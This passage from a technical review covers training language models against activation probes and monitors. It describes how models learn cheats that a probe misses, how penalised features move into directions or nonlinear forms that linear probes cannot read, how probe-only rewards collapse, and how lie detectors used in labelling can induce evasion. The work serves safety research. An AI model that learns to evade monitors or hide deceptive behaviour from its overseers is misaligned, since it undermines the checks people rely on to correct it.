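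The table gives an invented example in which cheating earns 0.5 more reward than honest work. The detected cheat starts at odds of 1 to 10 relative to honest work and scores two units higher on the probe. The missed cheat starts at odds of 1 to 1,000 and has the same probe score as honest work.

| KL coefficient β | Penalty weight λ | Odds of the detected cheat | Odds of the missed cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
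| 0.05 | 0.4 | 1 to 4,000 | 22 to 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 to 45 | 1 to 82 |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 1 to 18,000 | 1 to 82 |

With a low β, the penalty eliminates the cheat that the probe detects, but the undetected cheat replaces it. Raising β keeps the undetected cheat rare because it was rare in the starting model. A higher β also weakens the penalty on the detected cheat, but a larger λ compensates for this. Raising β works only if the starting model seldom uses the kinds of cheating that the probe misses. A high β can also limit honest improvement, so the finding that performance didn't suffer depends on the task.

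Activations also drift in ordinary reward-based training with no probe penalty, so a drop in the original probe's accuracy does not by itself show that the penalty caused it. In the forbidden-file task, drift could explain part of the decline from 98% to about 88% with detached scores. The drop to 57% with an attached score is too large for drift to explain, given how the other versions behaved under the same training.

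The Atlas and the study by Wong and colleagues report conflicting results on whether a detached penalty adds to this drift. The two studies used different environments and probes. Wong and colleagues note that earlier environments, such as the Atlas's, relied on prompts, fine-tuning or length penalties to get models to cheat. In their own study, the cheating emerged from training alone.

### A probe as the entire reward

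In all of these experiments, the model also earned a reward for its task. Gupta and Jenner found that models rewarded only for behaviour that a probe detects, with no separate task reward, can learn to evade some probes. A Stanford course report describes a related failure with a probe for correct answers, where the reward was unrelated to misbehaviour.

In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on the same kind of number game as in the forbidden-file task, but without the file. They first trained the model with a verifier, a program that gives 1 for a correct equation, 0.1 for a wrong but readable one and 0 for anything else. A linear probe on the activations at the end of the model's reasoning could then predict whether the answer that followed would be correct, with an AUROC of 0.98.

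The probe worked well for choosing between answers. When the model produced 16 answers to each problem and the probe selected one, accuracy was 12.1 percentage points higher than when the model produced a single answer.

The students then used the probe's estimated probability of correctness as the only reward, so the verifier's scores did not affect training. One run started from the model trained with the verifier, and another from an earlier version trained only on examples. The table gives average scores for the responses produced during training.

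| Training step | Probe, verifier-trained start | Verifier, verifier-trained start | Probe, earlier start | Verifier, earlier start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| 40 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.22 |
| 60 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.99 | 0.17 |

In the first run, the verifier's score fell by 25 percentage points while the probe's score approached its maximum. The two scores had moved together for about 30 steps, so a short trial would have looked safe. On separate test problems, the share of correct first answers fell from 55% to 24% in the first run and from 29% to 7% in the second.

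The probe had learned from responses in which correct answers tended to come with orderly, step-by-step reasoning. Yeung and Ramaswamy counted seven kinds of stock phrases associated with such reasoning. After verifier training, a typical response contained two of these phrases, and the number of phrases correlated with correctness at 0.32. After the second probe-rewarded run, a typical response contained more than four, and the correlation was close to zero. The model had learned to write in the style of a correct solution, and the probe kept rewarding that style even when the style no longer indicated correctness.

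Yeung and Ramaswamy attribute the failure to giving the policy "gradient access" to the probe. However, a separate copy of the model, updated every round, computed the score, so the score was detached in the sense used here, and detaching it did not prevent the collapse. The KL coefficient was also only 0.001, which left little to keep the policy near its starting point.

Multiplying the probe's score by the verifier's prevented the collapse. A wrong answer could then earn at most 0.1, however high its probe score. The trained model's first answer was correct 61.1% of the time, compared with 58.3% after training with the verifier alone. This difference is not statistically significant when each problem counts once, so there is no clear evidence that adding the probe helped. This method also requires a verifier, and developers are most tempted to use a probe as the reward when they don't have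 one.

The report also claims that training gave the probe's direction a causal role in the model's answers. Before training, pushing the activations along this direction had no more effect on accuracy than pushing them along a random one. After the first run, accuracy was 8.3 points higher with the probe's direction than with a random one at one strength, but 5.2 points lower at double that strength. With about 100 test cases, a difference of 8 points could easily be chance. The collapse is much better supported because it was large and occurred from both starting points, although there was only one run from each, using a small model.

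### Why the results differ

The studies differ in so many ways that comparing them can only suggest why their results differ. The clearest difference is how much reward the model can get honestly. In the forbidden-file task, the honest strategy reaches the full reward, so the model loses nothing by giving up the cheat. On the hard programming problems, the starting model solves only about one in five, and each undetected cheat gets 3 points more than a failed attempt. The experiment with easier problems changed this factor within a single study, and cheating became less common, so the reward available for honest work is the best-supported explanation.

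The data used to build the reader also matters, but perhaps only when the behaviour can take many forms. The coding probe that worked in *Steering RL Training* was trained on data that included the loophole, while the one that mostly failed in the later study was not. But Fel and colleagues succeeded with a direction from synthetic software tasks unrelated to the number game. Opening a forbidden file is a single, recognisable action, so a reader that detects it once will probably detect it again, whereas a reader may miss some of the many ways code can defeat a test.

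The two coding studies may disagree partly because they used different numbers of training steps and seeds. A model that looked safe after 200 steps might have learned to cheat by step 400, and testing three seeds can easily miss a failure that testing ten would reveal. Wong and colleagues changed the probe's design and training data along with the number of steps, so their results don't show how much each change contributed.

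## What happens to a penalised feature inside the model

A penalty can stop a behaviour without showing what happened to the feature that produced it. Fel and colleagues trained image classifiers not to use a feature and found that the feature can move to a new direction in the activations, disappear from the layer, or remain there in a form that no linear probe can read. The outcome determines which monitors still work after training.

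### Features that move or disappear

The evidence comes from the Waterbirds photographs, in which the background indicates the kind of bird during training. This time the researchers trained the image encoder as well as the classifier. They had kept the encoder fixed in the earlier test of penalty directions, so its activations couldn't change. Without a penalty, worst-group accuracy was 51.6%. Penalising the classifier's reliance on the background at the last layer raised it to between 93% and 97.7%.

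When the researchers kept the penalised direction fixed throughout training, accuracy rose, but the background's difference of means moved away from that direction. The classifier stopped responding to the original direction while the encoder began to represent the background along another one. Refitting the penalised direction often enough during training solves this. With a refit every 50 steps, worst-group accuracy rose from about 85% to about 95% and stayed there. When refits were 5,000 steps apart, the classifier came to rely on the background again after each one.

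Whether the feature disappears depends on the penalty's formula. Let g be the change in the classifier's output when the activation moves slightly along the background direction, and let p be the activation's position along that direction. One penalty is g², and another is (gp)². Training can lower both by shrinking g, so the classifier ignores the background. It can also lower (gp)² by shrinking p, so the encoder stops representing the background along that direction.

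With g², the average activations for the four combinations of bird and background stayed separate. With (gp)² and regular refits, the averages for land and water backgrounds merged for each kind of bird, and both the original monitor and a refitted nonlinear probe failed to detect the background. The nonlinear probe had more capacity than the classifier's own output layers, so those layers probably couldn't use the background either.

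Treating p as a constant when computing gradients closes this route, just as detaching a score does for a reward penalty. When the researchers let only a small fraction of the gradient through p, the background stayed as readable as it was without a penalty. When that fraction exceeded a certain threshold, the original monitor abruptly failed.

### Why a blocked feature comes back

Fel and colleagues explain the move to a new direction with a two-layer linear network. The input x consists of useful features c and one unwanted feature u. An encoder W turns the input into an activation z = Wx. A projection P then removes the direction that carries u at the start of the intervention, and an output layer w computes the prediction:

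ŷ = w · PWx.

Removing a direction completely is the limit of a very strong penalty. Training then continues with P fixed.

Let Wᵤ be the column of W that multiplies u, which is the direction along which the encoder represents this feature. The feature contributes u(Pw · Wᵤ) to the prediction. If y is the correct value, δ = ŷ − y is the error and the loss is ½δ², then the derivative of the loss with respect to Wᵤ is δu Pw. Gradient descent therefore changes Wᵤ at the rate

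dWᵤ/dt = −E[δu] Pw,

where E is the average over the training examples.

The factor E[δu] measures how strongly the remaining error δ varies with the unwanted feature u. In a well-trained model it is zero, because using u differently would not reduce the error. The projection removes a term βu from the prediction, where β is the weight of u in the best linear predictor. If u has variance 1 and is independent of the useful features, E[δu] changes from zero to −β, and the model can then reduce its error through any new encoding of u.

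Pw is the part of the output layer that remains after the projection. It can't be zero, because the useful features affect the prediction through it. The new encoding grows in the direction set by Pw, which the output layer already uses, while the old encoding stays unchanged because the removed direction receives no gradient.

Wᵤ does not appear on the right-hand side, so the new encoding can form even if the old one has been removed completely.

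As an invented example, suppose z₁ = c, z₂ = u and the prediction is 2z₁ + z₂. Blocking z₂ leaves Pw = (2, 0) and E[δu] = −1. A training step of size 0.01 then changes z₁ from c to c + 0.02u, so the prediction becomes 2c + 0.04u. If the output weights stay fixed, the coefficient of u in the prediction reaches 0.87 after 50 steps and approaches its original value of 1.

By then z₁ is close to c + 0.5u, so c and u share a direction. If the trainer refits to find the direction that now carries u in z, and removes that direction instead of the old one, the coefficient of c in the prediction drops from 2 to 1.2. Refitting can therefore remove useful information along with the unwanted feature.

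Stopping early can help when u is strongly correlated with the useful features, because the model first compensates by relying more on them and only later shifts back to u. In a simplified version of the model with a correlation of 0.95, stopping at the right moment leaves reliance on u at 53% of its original level, with 2% of the added loss remaining. If u is independent of the useful features, reliance on u is back to 86% by the time the loss has recovered that far.

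The derivation assumes that training still rewards the feature. A reward penalty can remove this incentive when honest work gets as much reward as cheating, as in the forbidden-file task. On the hard programming problems, honest work gets less reward than cheating, so the pressure to find an encoding that the probe misses is likely to be stronger.

### Features that linear probes cannot read

If the average activation is the same with and without the feature, any weighted sum a linear probe could compute also has the same average in both cases. The feature can still change the covariance of the activations, which measures how they vary together.

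Suppose that u is 1 when the feature is present and −1 when it is absent, and that a layer contains the two numbers h₁ = c and h₂ = uc, where c is positive or negative with equal probability. Both numbers average zero whether or not the feature is present, so no linear probe can use a difference in means. But h₁ and h₂ have the same sign when the feature is present and opposite signs when it is absent. The expression

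|h₁ + h₂| − |h₁ − h₂|

equals 2|c| with the feature and −2|c| without it. A layer of ReLU units, which replace negative inputs with zero, can compute these absolute values. A linear probe after that layer can then read the feature again.

Fel and colleagues saw this kind of encoding develop in a small residual network, in which each block adds its output to a running sum. The network had six useful inputs, one unwanted input and two ReLU blocks. After ordinary training, the researchers removed the direction along which the activations between the two blocks varied with the unwanted input. They then trained the network for 6,000 more steps, recomputing the direction at regular intervals in some runs.

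The table shows two sets of runs. R² is the share of the feature's variance that a linear probe predicts while the removal is active. The next column gives the network's accuracy just after a new removal, which tests whether its predictions still depend on a linear encoding. The labels are partly random, so even an ideal predictor makes errors.

| Runs | Refit interval | Linear probe R² | Accuracy after new removal | Best accuracy with the feature | Best accuracy without it |
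|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One seed | 20 steps or more | 0.90–0.93 | about 0.50 | 0.806 | 0.652 |
| One seed | 10 steps or fewer | at most 0.014 | 0.80 | 0.806 | 0.652 |
| Five seeds | never | 1.00 | 0.57–0.60 | 0.792 | 0.608 |
| Five seeds | 20 steps | 0.12–0.27 | 0.79 | 0.792 | 0.608 |

With slow refits or none, the network rebuilt a linear encoding that a linear probe could find. Removing it again lowered accuracy below what the useful features alone could support, as the shared direction in the derivation would suggest. With fast refits, the linear probe found little or nothing, but the network still used the feature almost perfectly. A nonlinear probe had an R² of 0.99 in the one-seed runs and 0.95 to 0.96 in the five-seed runs.

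The refitting interval at which the outcome changes varies between experiments. Refitting every 20 steps produced a linear encoding in the one-seed run but a nonlinear one in all five seeds of the other set. The outcome depends on how fast the network rebuilds the linear encoding compared with how often the trainer removes it.

The nonlinear encoding develops more slowly because a block below the removal has to strengthen it while the block above learns to decode it, and neither change reduces the loss much without the other. A weak form of the encoding is present even in an untrained network, because ReLU units mix their inputs. Frequent refits keep deleting the linear encoding, which gives the nonlinear one time to grow. In the five-seed runs, this took 600 to 800 steps. When the researchers took out the upper block, nothing could decode the nonlinear encoding, and accuracy fell to chance.

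Waterbirds shows a similar pattern. The researchers edited layer 9 of the trainable encoder with LEACE, a method that makes a layer's average activation the same with and without a feature. The original monitor's AUROC fell to 0.44 and a refitted linear probe reached only 0.59, but nonlinear probes stayed above 0.98. Within two layers, linear probes could detect the background again. At layer 9, land and water backgrounds had equal average activations but different covariances, which shows that the information survived in the covariance. It doesn't show that the encoder used exactly the same code as the small network.

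Two other erasure methods produced the same gap between linear and nonlinear probes. The reliance penalties at that layer did not, and the original monitor kept an AUROC of 0.98 to 1.00 under them. So the evidence for hidden nonlinear encodings comes from removing a feature's direction, which is more drastic than penalising it.

### How to check a trained model

Because each outcome defeats different monitors, Fel and colleagues propose five levels of monitoring. Each level relaxes another restriction on the original linear probe.

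| Level | Monitor | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The original probe, unchanged | The activations have changed in a way that defeats this probe, but the feature may still be easy to read |
| 2 | A new linear probe at the same layer | The feature is not linearly readable there, but a nonlinear form may remain |
| 3 | A new nonlinear probe at the same layer | The feature is absent from the layer or has a form that this probe can't learn |
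| 4 | A new probe at another layer of the same model | The feature is not readable at that layer either |
| 5 | A separate model that reads the input or output | That model doesn't detect the feature in the text |

The meaning of a success depends on which levels failed before it. If level 1 fails and level 2 succeeds, the linear encoding has changed. If level 2 fails and level 3 succeeds, the encoding is nonlinear. If only level 4 succeeds, the information may have bypassed the original layer, for instance through another token position, or a later layer may have decoded it. Success at level 5 shows that the text contains evidence of the feature, but not that the trained model represents it.

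To run the check, a trainer can pass the same held-out texts through the model before and after training, as in the harmlessness experiment. It helps to include a model trained for equally long without the penalty, because the *Obfuscation Atlas* showed that activations also drift in ordinary training. New probes need separate training and test examples, including examples of the unwanted behaviour. A successfully trained model may no longer produce that behaviour, so these examples usually have to come from the starting model or another source.

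In that experiment, Mistral's original monitor had failed after 400 updates with gradients flowing through the probe, but new linear probes reached an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.87 across the layers. New nonlinear probes scored only 0.02 to 0.04 higher, and the difference was similar in a model trained without the penalty. The harmfulness information was therefore still linearly readable, and level 2 was sufficient.

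The penalty was applied at layer 19, but probes fitted before training lost accuracy from about layer 6 onwards, because the gradient also changes the layers below the one where the penalty is applied. Switching to an original probe from another layer would therefore not have solved the problem, and a trainer who switches layers has to fit a new probe there.

None of these levels replaces a test of behaviour. In the small network, a linear probe found almost nothing, yet the predictions depended on the feature as much as before. A classifier may also represent the background clearly without using it. A direct test for an image classifier is to show it the same bird on both backgrounds and see whether the answer changes. For a language model, the trainer has to count cheating, lying or harmful answers with a grader that played no part in training, and also check that the answers are still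 useful.

### A test on toxic language

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, compared two ways of training against probes. They had Gemma-3-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model with no alignment training, respond to toxic comments from online discussions. A separate text classifier labelled the responses as toxic or not. Wehner and Fritz used these labels to fit linear probes on the average activation at layer 20, with 500 examples per probe.

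In the first method, the model wrote five responses to each of 10,000 prompts. The response with the lowest probe score became the preferred one in a DPO pair, and the one with the highest score became the rejected one. The probe scores were used only to select the pairs, so no gradients flowed through the probe. A baseline used the text classifier to choose the pairs instead.

In the second method, the researchers fine-tuned the model on 10,000 toxic comments, as a developer might with unfiltered data from social media. They added a penalty to the usual loss:

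loss = language-modelling loss + λ · (probe's estimated probability of toxicity).

The probe was fixed, and gradients flowed through it into the activations.

They then measured three kinds of probe on the trained models. The training probes, which had supplied the scores, and the held-out probes, which played no part in training, both came from the starting model, so they test level 1. The new probes were fitted to the trained model and therefore test level 2.

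| Training | Toxic responses | AUROC, training probes | AUROC, held-out probes | AUROC, new probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Fine-tuning, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning, one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Fine-tuning, ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

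The starting model gave toxic responses to 22 or 23% of prompts. DPO with probes reduced this to about 15%. The text classifier did slightly better, but it had an advantage because it also graded the results. The fine-tuning penalty prevented very little of the increase in toxicity. This makes sense because the training text was fixed, so the penalty could fall only if the model's activations for that text changed.

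Toxicity remained detectable after both kinds of probe-based training. After fine-tuning with one probe, that probe's AUROC was 0.942, compared with 0.974 without the penalty. A new probe reached 0.973. Wehner and Fritz think training mainly lowered the scores of toxic and non-toxic responses together. This would hardly change AUROC, which depends only on how responses rank, but a monitor with a fixed alarm threshold would start to miss toxic responses. A check at level 1 should also measure how many toxic responses the monitor catches at its original threshold.

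Surprisingly, DPO with a text classifier damaged detection more than DPO with probes. Wehner and Fritz suggest that preference training on probe scores encourages the model to keep the features that the probes read. But the DPO loss received only pairs of texts in both cases, so it's unclear how the model could have detected that a probe had chosen them. On the classifier-trained model, new probes scored 0.770 and held-out probes scored 0.866. This is also odd, because a new probe with enough data could learn the old weights and so should do at least as well as an old one. The new probes may have had too few toxic responses to learn from.

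Using ten probes instead of one didn't reduce toxicity further with either DPO or fine-tuning. Held-out and new probes were better at detection when ten probes were used with DPO, but there was little difference with fine-tuning. Wehner and Fritz conclude that a set of probes is largely unnecessary if the trainer can fit new ones afterwards. All the results come from one seed, and the toxicity rates come from 100 prompts, so a difference of three percentage points is three responses. The study provides stronger evidence for refitting probes than against using several.

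### What this implies for larger models

In the language-model experiments, refitted linear probes have usually recovered the penalised feature. They did so in the forbidden-file task, the harmlessness experiments and *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, where the researchers updated the training probes after every step. Frequent refits of the training probes hid the feature from linear probes in the small network, but not in this language-model experiment.

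One likely reason is that a probe penalty is a weaker constraint than removing a direction. The loss in that study only pushes activations to the safe side of a boundary, so harmful and benign text can remain linearly separable there. The small network also needed the unwanted feature to predict well, whereas a language model can often get its reward without misbehaving. Most of the harmlessness runs also had only 50 training steps, while the nonlinear code took hundreds of steps to develop. However, new linear probes also worked after 400 steps on Mistral. The first two differences would also apply to a larger model, but the third would not apply to a long training run.

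Fel and colleagues used this method on their largest models in an experiment on sycophancy, measured by how often a model changed its answer after the user objected. Preference training had made OLMo 3, an open language model, more sycophantic, although fewer than 1% of the training pairs looked sycophantic on their own. Filtering the data or subtracting a sycophancy score from the reward worked no better than lowering the learning rate. A penalty on reliance, which limited how much preference training used the sycophancy direction, kept sycophancy close to its earlier level and preserved the gains in general ability. The penalty worked on models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters.

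The derivation for residual networks predicts that every block below the penalised layer is pushed to rebuild the feature, and the changes in the 7-billion-parameter model fit this prediction. Copying five consecutive blocks from the penalised model into the ordinary one reproduced up to 76% of the reduction in sycophancy if the blocks ended at the penalised layer or one layer later. Copying single blocks from further up had no effect.

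However, they tested monitoring in only one 7-billion-parameter run, so the results at 13 and 32 billion parameters concern behaviour alone. In that run, the original direction's AUROC fell from 0.981 to 0.931, while a refitted linear probe's stayed at 1.0. The test was easy because the examples used fixed templates in which the model either apologised for its mistake or stood by its answer, so a probe could separate them by wording alone. The result doesn't show that a probe would detect a model that gives in to the user without saying so.

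Fel and colleagues say it is still unknown whether monitoring will keep working in frontier models and training runs. Their theory gives a reason to expect pressure towards new encodings wherever training still rewards the penalised feature, but a network with seven inputs can't show how strong or how fast that pressure would be in a frontier model. Larger models also have more layers in which to decode a nonlinear form. The researchers don't claim that their three outcomes are the only ones. A model could combine the feature with several others at once, or spread it across layers or token positions, and each encoding would probably need a different kind of probe.

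## Comparison with conventional reward models

When no program can check an answer, developers usually score it with a reward model. A reward model also computes its score from a network's activations, which makes it similar to an activation reader. Several experiments combine reward models with activation readers, and one replaces the reward model with probes.

### Training a reward model

The training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, each with a label for the response that an annotator preferred. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn such choices into scores, assumes that each response has a hidden quality r and that only the difference in quality affects the choice:

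P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ( r(y⁺) − r(y⁻) ), with σ as in the DPO loss.

If the two qualities are equal, the annotator picks each response half the time. A difference of 1 raises the chance of picking the better response to 73%, and a difference of 3 raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the network to minimise

loss = −log σ( r(y⁺) − r(y⁻) ).

The loss for a pair is 0.97 if the network scores the preferred response 0.5 lower than the rejected one, and 0.13 if it scores the preferred response 2 higher. DPO uses the same loss, with βΔ in place of the difference in rewards.

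To build the network, developers typically take a pretrained language model and replace the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number:

r = w · h + b,

where h is the last activation. This is the formula for a linear probe. If training changed only w, the result would be a linear probe for whatever separates preferred responses from rejected ones. Developers often train the rest of the network as well, as Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, did with networks of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The activations then change to make preferences easier to read, whereas a probe has to use the features that the network already has.

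The practical differences are whose activations supply the score, what labels train the readout, and what the score measures.

| Scorer | Activations | Labels | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | A separate network, usually retrained along with the readout | Preferences between responses | Overall quality |
| Reader on the policy | The model in training | Examples with and without the feature | One feature |
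| Reader on a frozen model | An unchanged copy or another model | Examples with and without the feature | One feature |

### Detection, labels and cost

A reward model processes only the policy's text, so it can miss a lie that only the policy's own activations reveal. A reader on a frozen model has the same limitation. Fel and colleagues point out that an external judge can't measure reliance either, because that requires access to the model's computation.

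A reward model has the advantage over an activation reader when nobody can list the qualities that make a response good. Annotators only have to choose the better response, and training picks up whatever predicts their choices. Its typical side effects come from learning preferences that annotators don't want in the model. For example, annotators often prefer answers that agree with them, even if they don't want a sycophantic model, and the reward model learns this preference too. An activation reader's side effects come from features that overlap with its target. In the refusal experiments, for example, the penalty also made models refuse harmless requests more often.

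Preference training often needs hundreds of thousands of pairs, as in the refusal experiments. Some activation readers need only a few hundred examples because the pretrained network already represents the feature, but a reader for a difficult feature can need as many labels as a reward model does.

Once the activations are available, computing a linear reader's score for an activation of 4,096 numbers takes 4,096 multiplications per token, compared with roughly 8 billion to run an 8-billion-parameter reward model. A reader on a frozen model usually requires running that model on every response to get its activations. But training with a KL penalty already runs the starting model to get its token probabilities, so the same pass can supply the activations.

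A reader is also easier to inspect than a reward model, whose single score combines everything that influenced the annotators. The reader's score refers to one named feature, and its token scores show which words raised it. The name can still be misleading if the reader's training examples differed in something other than the feature.

### Over-optimisation

A policy trained hard enough against a reward model can keep gaining reward while its answers get worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this by using a large "gold" reward model in place of human annotators. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels, optimised policies against the proxies, and tracked the gold score. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

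R(d) = d(a − b log d), where d = √KL

and KL is the divergence between the trained policy and the starting one. The constants a and b depend on the proxy's size and training data. With invented values of a = 0.6 and b = 0.2, the gold score rises to about 1.5 at d = 7.4, then declines and is back at its starting value at d = 20.

The constants changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, so the researchers could predict how much true reward a proxy of a given size would yield. Larger policies gained less from the optimisation but over-optimised by about the same amount. A KL penalty can keep a policy from moving too far, but in these experiments, at a given divergence, it raised the proxy score without measurably improving the gold score.

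Methods that train no separate reward model have the same problem. Rafailov, Chittepu, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the same formula fitted the win rates of models trained with methods such as DPO. They also tested a correction for length, similar to the offset that Bhalla and colleagues use for other features. The correction changed the trade-off between KL and win rate but did not reduce over-optimisation, and may have made it worse. Activation penalties could fail in the same way, because removing one known bias leaves the reward's other errors in place.

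More recent work explains how far a given amount of preference data can take a policy. Aouad and colleagues model the true rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ_R. If M is the number of comparisons, K is the KL budget and p is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt, the average gain over the starting policy is at most

σ_R √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) ).

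The KL budget and the comparison data each limit how much the policy can improve. With a KL budget of K, the policy can do about as well as choosing the best of eᴷ responses, and the best of n normal draws is about σ_R √(2 log n) above the average. But M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, so the data can't identify good responses beyond those. The KL budget should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data. With p = 1, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the limit set by the data by 38%.

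In their experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model labelled 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and the best gold score grew roughly with √(log M). This formula fitted the results excellently, but log M without the square root fitted almost as well, and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. The results therefore support very slow growth more strongly than they support this exact formula. The researchers also selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model instead of training a policy.

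The theory doesn't show whether a reader would withstand more optimisation than a reward model. It assumes that the quality of one response is unrelated to the quality of another, but both readers and reward models are useful because they generalise between responses. The number-game experiment, in which a probe supplied the whole reward, shows that readers can fail in the same way as reward models.

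### Probes as the reward for factual accuracy

*Features as Rewards*, from the AI interpretability company Goodfire, addresses hallucinations, which are false claims that a model presents as fact. Checking them usually takes a web search, which is too slow and expensive to repeat for every rollout. The researchers ran a large set of checks once, trained probes to predict the results, and used the probes during the model's training.

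The model was Gemma-3-12B-IT, and the prompts asked for long, detailed answers on subjects such as medicine, law and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, extracted nearly 5 million claims from about 77,000 answers and checked each claim twice with web search. It rated 65% as supported and 23% as unsupported, and the rest were unclear. The average answer contained about 65 claims, 15 of them unsupported.

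The researchers then had Gemma respond to each unsupported claim by maintaining, retracting or correcting it, and Gemini graded the results. Only 15% of the corrections fixed the error without adding a new one, while 69% of the retractions withdrew the unsupported claim. Correction is harder because the model has to supply the right answer.

These labels were used to train four probes on the activations of the original Gemma. One finds the claims in an answer, and another estimates whether each claim is false. The other two grade corrections and retractions. All four are more complex than linear probes because they use attention to combine information from different tokens.

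During training, a frozen copy of Gemma processes the policy's answers, and the first two probes pick out likely hallucinations. The policy then gets a chance to maintain, retract or correct each one. The reward for a correction or retraction is

reward = legibility × substance × probe score.

The frozen Gemma also supplies the first two factors, legibility and substance, by rating the text in words. Legibility requires a readable continuation that doesn't mention the grading set-up. Substance requires the policy to identify exactly what was wrong, so a vague apology earns no reward, however high its probe score. Because retractions are easier than corrections, the researchers added an adjustable weight that kept the ratio of corrections to retractions near 60 to 40.

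The headline result is a 58% reduction in hallucinations, but this applies to the trained model together with the probes, which keep running when the model is in use. The system generates 32 candidate corrections for each flagged claim, chooses one with the help of the reward probes, and inserts it into the answer. The reduction has three parts:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
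| The trained model makes fewer false claims by itself | 10 |
| Inserted corrections lead to fewer errors later in the answer | 35 |
| The corrections and retractions resolve false claims | 13 |

Only the first part remains if a developer uses the trained model without the probes. This part is an encouraging side effect, because the reward applied to the corrections, not the original answers. The largest part depends less on training. With the same monitoring and inserted corrections, the original Gemma already achieved a 25-point reduction from this source, according to Goodfire's summary of *Features as Rewards*. Answers with inserted corrections also contained 7% fewer claims, which may explain a little of the improvement.

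The system still missed many errors, flagging 56% of the trained model's false claims. Of the claims it flagged, it corrected 22%, retracted 36% and handled 42% badly.

After training, scores on ten standard benchmarks mostly stayed within one point of the original model's, although a broad knowledge test fell from 69.2 to 67.2. The reward probes worked about as well on the trained policy's activations as on the frozen model's. That comparison used one seed and 360 training steps, and the researchers say the policy could still learn to evade the probes with more optimisation.

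Computing the rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,800. The researchers estimate that Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000, or 90 times as much. Goodfire's summary gives a lower figure of about $2,500 for all 360 steps, so the ratio is approximate. The ratio also excludes the cost of the original labelling, which took about a million requests to Gemini, with ten claims per request and two checks per claim. The saving is therefore greatest for a developer who reuses the probes for a long training run or several runs.

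Gemma itself would be a cheaper judge, so the researchers also asked it to rate corrections from 1 to 10. When each method was used to select from 256 candidates, the probes' choices succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than Gemma's. Gemma's activations therefore contain information that isn't reflected in its ratings. However, the comparison favours the probes, because they were trained on hundreds of thousands of graded examples and Gemma was given none.

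The researchers argue that small probes on pretrained features should be harder to exploit than a full reward model. A large network can fit limited preference data in many ways, some of which generalise badly, while a small probe can fit it in fewer ways. This is plausible, but they mainly compare the probes with language models used as judges, not with a reward model trained on the same labels. The set-up also resembles a reward model in most respects, except that the network beneath the probe stays frozen.

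The results also call for caution because the same Gemini model and prompts produced both the training labels and the final evaluation. If Gemini makes an error consistently, the evaluation could count it as a success. The researchers checked samples by hand to reduce this risk.

### A sycophancy penalty inside a reward model

A developer who already has a reward model can train a probe on its activations and use the probe's score as a penalty. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024) was an early test of this, using a linear probe to score sycophancy and subtracting that score from the reward. The formula is the usual r − λs, but both terms come from the reward model, and training the policy can't change that model's activations on a given text.

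The sycophancy probe was built from about 400 labelled examples. A probe trained only on questions of opinion gave high scores to any agreement, even with a user who said that the Earth is round. The training set therefore also included questions with known answers, and agreement was labelled as sycophantic only when the user was wrong. The resulting probe was 94% accurate on test examples. The penalty's weight, λ, was set so that the penalty varied 0.75 times as much as the original reward between responses to the same prompt.

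The sycophancy test used requests for feedback on poems that the user claimed to like or dislike. A language model compared each answer with the feedback given when the user expressed no opinion. The positivity gap is how often feedback was more positive than this baseline when the user claimed to like the poem, minus how often it was when the user claimed to dislike it. A model that ignores the user's opinion has a gap near zero.

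The researchers generated up to 32 responses per poem with a fixed model and chose the one with the highest reward, rather than training the policy. As the number of candidates increased, the gap grew with the original reward from UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model, but shrank when the penalty was added. A second reward model, Starling-RM, reduced the gap even without a penalty, and the penalty reduced it further.

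This result supports the idea that a reward model represents sycophancy clearly enough to correct for it. The result is weak evidence about training, because a fixed model can't learn to produce sycophantic text that the probe misses. The study also doesn't establish how much the penalty lowers the quality of the feedback.

### Lie detectors in preference labelling

A detector can also affect training through the labels alone. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) studies a labelling scheme that could save developers money. Cheap annotators label most of the data, and an activation-based lie detector flags suspicious responses for more careful and expensive annotators.

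The researchers built a dataset of 65,000 prompts, each with a truthful and a deceptive response. In one prompt, a company app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and an executive asks whether anything unusual has happened. Using 5% of the data, the researchers trained the detector, a linear probe on the final token at the middle layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

Simulated annotators then chose between responses according to the Bradley–Terry formula. A truthful response had a reward of 1, a lie that the detector missed had 2, and a lie that it caught had −1. An undetected lie therefore beat the truth 73% of the time. The same formula gives a detected lie a 12% chance of beating the truth, although the paper gives about 5%. The researchers used these preferences to run DPO or to train a reward model for GRPO.

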